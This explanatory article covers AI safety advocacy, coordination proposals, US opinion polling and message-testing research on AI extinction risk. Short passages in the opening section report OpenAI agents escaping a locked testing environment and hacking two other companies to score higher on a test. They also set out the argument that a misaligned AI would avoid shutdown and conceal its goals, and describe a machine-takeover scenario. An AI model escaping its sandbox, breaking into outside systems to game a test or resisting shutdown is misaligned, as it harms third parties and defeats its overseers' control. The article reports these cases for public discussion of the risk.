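# Public and Business-Owner Advocacy on AI Safety and International Coordination

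## AI extinction risk and what campaigners ask of governments

Advocacy on AI safety is the attempt by people outside government to change how governments handle the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Its best-known early supporters were computer scientists. By 2026 trade unions, churches, parents' groups, business owners and employees of the AI companies had joined them. Much of the advocacy concerns existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Campaigners aim most of their demands at frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Many of them also want countries to act together, because they doubt that one country would restrain its companies while a rival kept developing AI.

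### Why some researchers fear a loss of control

Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, within about a decade, according to the preamble of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Engineers train such a system until it scores well, rather than writing it line by line, and then know mostly how it behaved during testing. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote, in a comment reprinted in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If training leaves a system with a goal slightly different from the intended one, it would have reason, even without malice, to gather resources, avoid shutdown and conceal the difference, because all three would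 help it achieve that goal, whatever it is.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small-scale case in which its agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The other half of the argument is that AI could improve too quickly for humans to check it. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, each generation could shorten the wait for the next. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Writing code is only part of research, so the figure does not mean that AI systems are already improving themselves without people, but it does show that the company has handed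 over much of the work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whom Zvi quotes, describes an end state in which machines copy themselves, run their own factories and crowd humanity out.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award in computer science for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Soares says experts disagree over whether the chance is 2 to 20% or 90% or more. These are personal judgements, as there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

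### Why others doubt it or worry about something else

Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* that experts disagree about whether and when superintelligence will arrive, and that some question whether current techniques can produce it. The argument for extinction risk also requires accepting that superintelligence is feasible, that training will leave it with unintended goals, that tests and security will miss the problem, and that nobody can reverse the result. Someone who gives each of these four claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, reaches an overall estimate of about 6%, while someone who gives each a 90% chance reaches about 66%. People who disagree only moderately about each claim can therefore reach very different estimates.

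A sceptic can fairly see the Hugging Face break-in, taken on its own, as an ordinary security failure that a company found, disclosed and began repairing. The counterargument is that repair after the fact works only while the damage stays small, so the two sides still disagree about how capable the next systems will be.

When the heads of AI companies signed an extinction warning in 2023, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that it is powerful. Companies do sometimes exaggerate what their products can do. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, recalls an OpenAI researcher's claim that ChatGPT had solved open mathematical problems, when it had found answers already online. That 2025 incident is poor evidence about the models of 2026. Marketing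 is also a more plausible motive for company executives than for retired professors.

Others accept that there is some risk but rank nearer harms higher. In spring 2026, forty organisations wrote to Congress asking it to put workers first in federal AI law, with an emphasis on discrimination and workplace rights (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against superintelligence, later signed the letter, so the two causes can share supporters even if they compete for legislators' time. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's work "doomerism" that will slow innovation and cede ground to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

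### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

The China objection has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two players, A and B, can be firms or countries, and each chooses to slow down or to race. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second, and higher is better. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
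| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B both slow, progress comes later and more safely, and each gets 3. If both race, the danger is high and neither gains a lead, so each gets 1. If only one races, it takes the market or the strategic advantage and gets 4, while the other gets 0. A therefore gets more by racing whether B slows (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

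Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, argued at a protest in San Francisco in November 2026 that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI will pull ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China will. AFP's account of the protest appears in enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*.

A promise to slow down changes the payoffs only if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose an agreement takes 2 points from any player caught racing. If inspectors catch every violation, slowing yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player slows, and 0 rather than −1 if the other player races, so both players slow. If inspectors catch a violator only with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 2*p*. Slowing then yields more only when 2*p* is greater than 1, so inspectors must catch more than half of all violations. This explains the interest in verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement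 comply.

The numbers in the table also depend on a belief about risk, and much of the argument over coordination is about which numbers are right. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builder, would write 0, 0 in every cell where anybody races. Racing then never beats slowing, and the main task is to convince the other side of the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible would rate racing together above slowing together and would see no dilemma.

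### Four demands that people confuse

Campaigners differ in what they want governments to do. One citizen's petition, Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, lists an outright ban, a pause, a new federal agency and a worldwide ban, though a legislator could support any one of these and oppose the rest.

Binding national safety standards let companies keep building AI as long as they meet legally enforced requirements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles from a broad American-led coalition, says that "AI development shall be governed by independent safety standards and rigorous oversight." It also calls for chatbots to be tested before release, as drugs are. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a related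 body in July 2026 that would develop risk benchmarks and evaluate new models before their broad release. Its standards would be binding only if the law stopped companies from releasing models that fail.

A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of frontier AI development without stopping it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down." In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws issued a joint statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), calling on the laboratories to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been less specific about timing, speaking of "the need to pace it as the models get more capable." A pause goes further than a slowdown by halting some work for a time. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and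 Representative Greg Casar introduced, includes a pause. It would restrict systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a federal review process is running, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*.

Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want governments to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". That is a fair description, since work on medical or industrial AI short of superintelligence could continue. The statement does not specify who would certify the consensus or how much public support would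 be enough.

According to Landes, the Sanders–Casar bill combines a temporary pause with a ban on superintelligence that has no end date, so lifting the ban would take a new act of Congress. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also treats the two measures separately, attaching the condition about safety mechanisms to the pause. Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026) reported that Sanders asked the Senate for both measures on 2 December 2026.

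A treaty with verification could require common standards, a slowdown or a prohibition. It would also commit other countries to the same limit and let outsiders check compliance. The roughly 150 San Francisco protesters wanted the American and Chinese leaders to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI had proposed a draft in May modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants governments to take an earlier step and build the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination", though he allows that they may never need to use it.

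### How the demand left expert circles, and came back

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to pause the development of more powerful models, but no major company did. O'Brien notes that Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. This is roughly the behaviour the payoff table predicts.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not call for any particular law. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Most signatories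 were technologists. By a rough count, eight of the first fifty came from outside technology, including a congressman, the climate writer Bill McKibben and a former United Nations disarmament chief.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, made a specific demand and drew a different group of signatories. O'Brien names fifteen of them, and eleven are not technologists, including Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the Virgin founder Richard Branson, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) adds evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. Reporters pick famous names, so O'Brien's selection can't be used to estimate the share of non-technologists on the whole list,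 and the institute gives no breakdown by profession.

The total number of signatures is uncertain. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. One count on the statement's own page is 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's index of open letters, whose newest entry dates from March 2026, gives 134,015. The count of 71,390 is most likely the older one, in which case the list has roughly doubled since that October.

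The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 widened the coalition by covering more subjects. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, describes how organisations drafted its 33 principles in several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. One principle calls for prohibiting superintelligence, and others cover child protection, labelling and the liability of executives. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America all endorsed the declaration, as did small firms such as True North Tutors and Travel By Crystal. Of the first twenty individual endorsers, eighteen work outside computing. However, an endorsement of 33 principles is weak evidence of support for any one of them, and a teachers' union may care far more about chatbots and children than about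 extinction.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, again came from insiders, as only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it. A copy of the list from launch day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. Only a few signatories hold non-technical jobs, such as a recruiter, a labour economist and a public-sector salesman. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The letter's strength was the seniority of its signatories more than its breadth of support, as a tally that Zvi reproduces puts them at about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

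The signatories asked for less than the public figures had. They want Washington to work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They are asking for the means to slow development, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Soares called this "softpedaling". Zvi defends the wording because people who disagree about the danger or the timing could all sign it. Both can be right, since a vaguer text attracts more senior signatories but commits them to less.

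### From belief to agreement

None of these signatures binds a government. Public concern would have to pass through five stages to produce an international agreement: belief, salience, pressure on legislators, a national position and the agreement itself. People must first believe that the danger is real. The issue must then become salient, meaning that it weighs in how they vote and act. In the poll published with the Declaration, 69% said superintelligence should wait until someone proves it safe, but a voter who holds that view may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Legislators come under pressure when they expect to gain or lose something by their answer. They and the executive must then settle on a national position despite opposition from people with a great deal at stake. Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios. An agreement needs at least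 one more government, most obviously China's, to accept the same limit and submit to the same checks.

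## What the public thinks about AI risk

Opinion polls can measure the first two of these stages, belief and salience. In 2026 most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, and between a quarter and a third thought human extinction likely or a high risk. Very few ranked AI among the issues they cared about most.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of American adults thought in late September that AI was developing too quickly in their country. About a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, conducted the poll. Reuters and Ipsos asked the same month whether slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing. According to The Straits Times'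 *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and almost a third were unsure or gave no answer.

In a September poll of Americans by CBS News and YouGov, the most common preference was to slow AI down, and very few people wanted to halt it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

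In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about a list of dangers from AI, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of it increasing economic inequality. Human extinction ranked last at 33%, about the same share as saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier (34%).

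In an early summer poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 18% were more excited.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) was published in June but is based on interviews from the previous October. Respondents seemed more wary of AI than opposed to it. While 48.6% put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, only about 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits. Half disagreed, and 61% supported research involving AI.

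| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | 7–16 October 2025 | 2,519 adults | Eom and colleagues |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Jain |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | The Straits Times |
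| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Labow |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | The Pulse of NH |

The AP-NORC and ABC polls used probability panels, whose organisers pick people at random and invite them to join. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, which people sign up for themselves. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to match the population on age or education, but they can't be sure that volunteers think like other people of the same age and education. The institute's stated margin of error, 4.2 points, doesn't account for any such difference.

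Polls differ on which age groups worry most about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Fox News also found voters 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say AI use was moving too fast. Several other pollsters found the reverse. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. People under 30 were also more worried than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that 53% of adults under 30 took a negative view of AI in February and March, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement, and a campaign would be unwise to choose its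 audience by age based on any one of these polls.

Polls that reach beyond the United States are harder to find. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that promotes public engagement with AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe in 2025. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. None of these surveys covers China.

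### How the question changes the answer

Support for a policy in a poll depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, the ban lost by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was thus 42 points lower when voters had another way to object to an unregulated industry. The institute interprets the first result more as a rejection of deregulation than as a call for a ban. A similar pair of questions about local data centres, with the ban worded identically in both, showed the same pattern. The ban received 57% support against a centre with no AI rules and 38% against one with safeguards.

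The same voters expressed much more support for prohibition when they only had to agree or disagree. Some 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is close to the conditional prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence demands. Part of the gap between 82% and 21% reflects a difference in the AI being described, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But an agree/disagree question also offers no alternative and mentions no drawbacks, and some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. Few voters object to the principle, but the 21% figure is a better guide to what happens when a legislator can offer safety standards instead.

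Campaigners for a prohibition could fairly reply that the choice was less clear than it looks. The standards option required companies to prevent AI from evading human control. If nobody can yet do that for superintelligence, a strictly enforced standard would block superintelligence just as a ban would. Voters who chose standards may have wanted this or something much milder, and their answers don't show which.

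Surveys that ask about each policy separately don't show how people would choose between them. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from autumn 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third must therefore have supported both, although a pause would stop the development that the other policy would regulate. In the same survey, 64% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions. That figure combines the 30% who never want it built with those who would allow it once someone confirms it is safe.

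Respondents in that survey had also just read a description of superhuman AI, which included benefits, critics' warnings, and the claim that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Giving people information is defensible when the subject is unfamiliar, but the answers then reflect the views of people who have read the description, and most voters haven't.

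Even the share of people who expect superintelligence depends on how pollsters ask about it. After reading the description, 67% of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. YouGov (2026) never used the term and asked Americans in spring 2026 to compare AI with professionals at particular tasks. Only 28% expected AI to be better than professionals at scientific research in ten years, barely more than the 26% who thought it already was. For running a business, the ten-year figure was 14%. Many people who say they fear extinction are therefore probably not picturing the self-improving research systems that worry Hinton or Soares. They may be thinking of hackers, weapons or films. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for the Los Angeles Times story, mentioned *The Terminator*, though his main worry was losing his job to a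 self-driving truck.

Questions about extinction also differ in wording. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, ABC asked whether the risk was high, and YouGov, in an older question, asks how concerned people are about it. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could truthfully answer both "unlikely" and "very concerned", so the difference between June's 27% and October's 33% should not be read as a six-point rise.

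Some of the pollsters have a stake in the outcome. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent but also advocates regulation, the Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and the Seismic Foundation wants more public action on AI. The other polls come from news organisations, universities and commercial firms. A campaign group can report accurate figures from a question that favours its position, so the wording matters more than the sponsor. The AI Policy Institute publishes all of its wording. It found majority support for federal oversight on eight different questions, but the level ranged from 59% to 78%, and the institute can choose which figure to publicise.

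### Slower, but still ahead of China

In the CBS News poll, most people preferred to slow AI development, and most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views seem to conflict, but respondents could endorse both because CBS didn't ask them to choose between them.

In two polls that made people choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities chose care. The Straits Times reports that 73% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split in a December 2025 Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.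 In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did.

So most Americans want both safety and a lead over the rival country, and they put safety first. These goals are compatible in principle, because if both countries slow down, the one in front can stay in front. In the payoff table above, such a voter prefers the cell where both players slow down and fears the one where only their own side does. Some would rather hold the rival back. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware.

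There is good reason to distrust the 73% figure from Reuters/Ipsos, though, because "safely and responsibly" is an attractive phrase and respondents gave up nothing by choosing it. Opponents of a slowdown will ask voters a harder question, roughly whether the United States should slow down even if China does not, and the poll doesn't show how many people would still choose safety then. It does show that the China argument isn't enough by itself to make most people choose speed.

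### Fear of extinction without votes

The Argument's poll asked voters whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and which two issues mattered most to them. Jain reports that 27% thought extinction was likely, but only 6% put AI in their top two. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without prioritising AI, only about 2% both thought it likely and prioritised AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with roughly one in eighteen of the remaining voters (about 4 points out of 73). Rounding makes both ratios approximate, but fear of extinction seems to have had little to do with whether a voter prioritised AI. About two-thirds of the voters who did prioritise it did not think extinction likely, so presumably they were motivated by jobs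 or something else.

Asking voters for their top two issues can miss concern about AI, because a voter who ranks it third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Even so, 6% is low given that over a quarter of voters expect AI to end humanity.

One likely reason is that people expect AI to affect society much more than it affects them personally. In YouGov's spring poll, 61% said AI would affect society a lot, and 19% said it would affect their own lives a lot. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern for risk, with 48.6% of people putting AI in the top two risk categories for society and 24.1% doing so for themselves. This gap is odd if the danger in question is extinction, which would affect everyone, but similar gaps appear with other distant threats. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see an effect in their own lives. He points out that voters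 opposed banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common.

The parties don't give worried voters an obvious way to express their concern either. In September, 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and in October, 49% told ABC's pollsters that they trusted neither. Voters who are anxious about AI but see no difference between the candidates on it will reasonably base their vote on other issues.

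An issue's salience can rise quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worries that AI will become salient only through a crisis. The comparison is imperfect because the abortion ruling changed people's legal rights on a particular day, and a gradual loss of control might not happen on any single day. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean they will base their own votes on it.

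### Whether concern is rising

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare. Most polls capture opinion at a single point in time, and each pollster words the question differently. The longest useful series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how worried they are that AI could wipe out humanity.

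The table shows the share of respondents very or somewhat concerned about extinction from AI beside the share who expect AI to have negative effects on society. A dash means there is no figure. The first extinction figure comes from an April 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 adults. The second appears in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the third in a MarketingProfs summary, and the 2025 figures in YouGov (2025). YouGov has also asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, most recently in its spring 2026 poll.

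| Date | Concerned AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| April 2025 | – | 41% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | – | 46% |

Concern about extinction from AI fell after the initial attention to ChatGPT but had mostly recovered by June 2025. Samples of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of up to 4 points, so the six-point rise from March to June 2025 is close to the smallest change that two such polls can reliably detect. YouGov later found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that wording also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

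General pessimism about AI has increased more clearly, though most of the increase on YouGov's measure came before the summer of 2025. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70% between the same two polls (Quinnipiac, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

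Without the original questions and dates, the widely repeated claim that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years is not good evidence about public opinion. People who argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction sometimes attribute the finding to the Seismic Foundation, but it does not appear in the release announcing the foundation's 2025 survey. The only 67% in the release is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. The release also describes a single survey, and measuring a two-year fall would require an earlier one with the same question. In YouGov's series, concern about extinction fell by only three points between April 2023 and June 2025, with a deeper dip in between. Even a real fall up to mid-2025 would not show what the public thinks in 2026.

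### What the summer's incidents can explain

The events of 2026 may not explain the public's unease about AI. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI might wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%.

A majority already favored slower AI development before the break-in and the resignation. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% support in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. A second poll in the same series, which ended on 1 June, found 65% (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September, after both events, was no higher, at 64%. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), dated 13 July, found that 61% of adults described themselves as anxious about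 the rise of AI even before the two events.

The Reuters/Ipsos series offers the best before-and-after comparison because the same pollster repeated the same question. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest since the series began in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the difference is about 4, and the three-point rise may be real but could easily be chance. August is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the July break-in, which had already been in the news for weeks.

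Even a clear jump in September could not have been attributed to the resignation. AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown that month, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed that news. The midterm campaign was under way, and worry about jobs had been growing for at least a year. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about AI in other ways too.

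The events may have changed who was worried more than how many people were. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Economist/YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. Between the two polls, President Trump came out against slowing AI development, and The Pulse of NH reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Different pollsters and slightly different wording could account for some of the change, so the partisan shift is not yet established. If it is real, the national total stayed flat because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so, and that split is a greater threat to a campaign that depends on both parties than a small fall in the average would be.

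## How people are persuaded about AI risk

Campaigners who want to turn unease about AI into political pressure disagree about which risks to emphasize. Some would talk mainly about extinction, because they most want governments to prevent it. Others would start with harms that people can already picture, such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children, and fraud, and hope that the resulting laws also reduce the risk of extinction.

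### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction attracts attention but doesn't get people to act. They point out that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement, and that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low throughout. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, so they have a professional interest in which messages campaigners choose. The paper attributes the lack of action to three features of human psychology.

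Warnings about AI risk may fail because people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminding people of their own death makes them anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to what they already believe and dismissing the message. If so, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", from the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would get people's attention but then lead them to reject the warning.

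People also misjudge exponential growth, because they expect the same amount of change in each period. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months. After five years, it can do tasks that take 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Someone who expects the length to grow by an hour every six months would predict 11 hours. That person would find a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself implausible.

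The remaining barrier is that people see no link between AI risk and their own lives. People remember information better, and engage with it more, when they can relate it to themselves. Parents can imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot more easily than a machine takeover, which nobody has lived through. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" also rose at the time.

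Psychologists have studied all three effects in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence of them for AI. The claim about death is the weakest, because Many Labs 4, a replication project across 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce a classic result of terror management theory. The search data fit several explanations, since a teenager's death is also a news story with a family, a lawsuit and a named company.

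*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it dealt with mass death and still influenced opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, extinction warnings might work better once people have seen AI systems do serious damage.

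A campaigner may also be able to make a remote danger feel personal without changing the subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested this with cuts to American science funding. Some participants worked with an AI tool on a story in which they had to wait 14 months for a specialist appointment because of cuts to medical training grants. Others read about a girl whose cancer had been cured, or used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The personalised stories made the distant policy risk feel close. The technique may not carry over to AI risk, because a delayed appointment is far easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

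### What the message tests measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly picked messages, and respondents chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

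The scores are relative, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. The test had no comparison group without messages, so it can't show that even the jobs messages would increase action. Respondents also only predicted their own behaviour and were not given a petition to sign.

The study tested three sentences per theme, a small sample of what a campaign could say. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Better-written extinction messages might also have scored higher. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the text it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

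Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, proposed a study that would come closer to measuring action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern and low participation. The organisation planned to divide people among eight conditions covering different AI harms, then record what they intended to do and whether they took actions such as signing a petition.

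In a pre-registered, randomised trial in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The petition figure combines all participants, so it can't show which harm led people to sign. If the trial kept its eight planned conditions and divided participants equally among them, each group had about 430 people, and a difference in signing rates of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

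The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) gives another account of Social Change Lab's research, in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. Both accounts could be accurate, because people may worry most about AI-enabled warfare but be more willing to act on something they think they can stop, such as a data centre.

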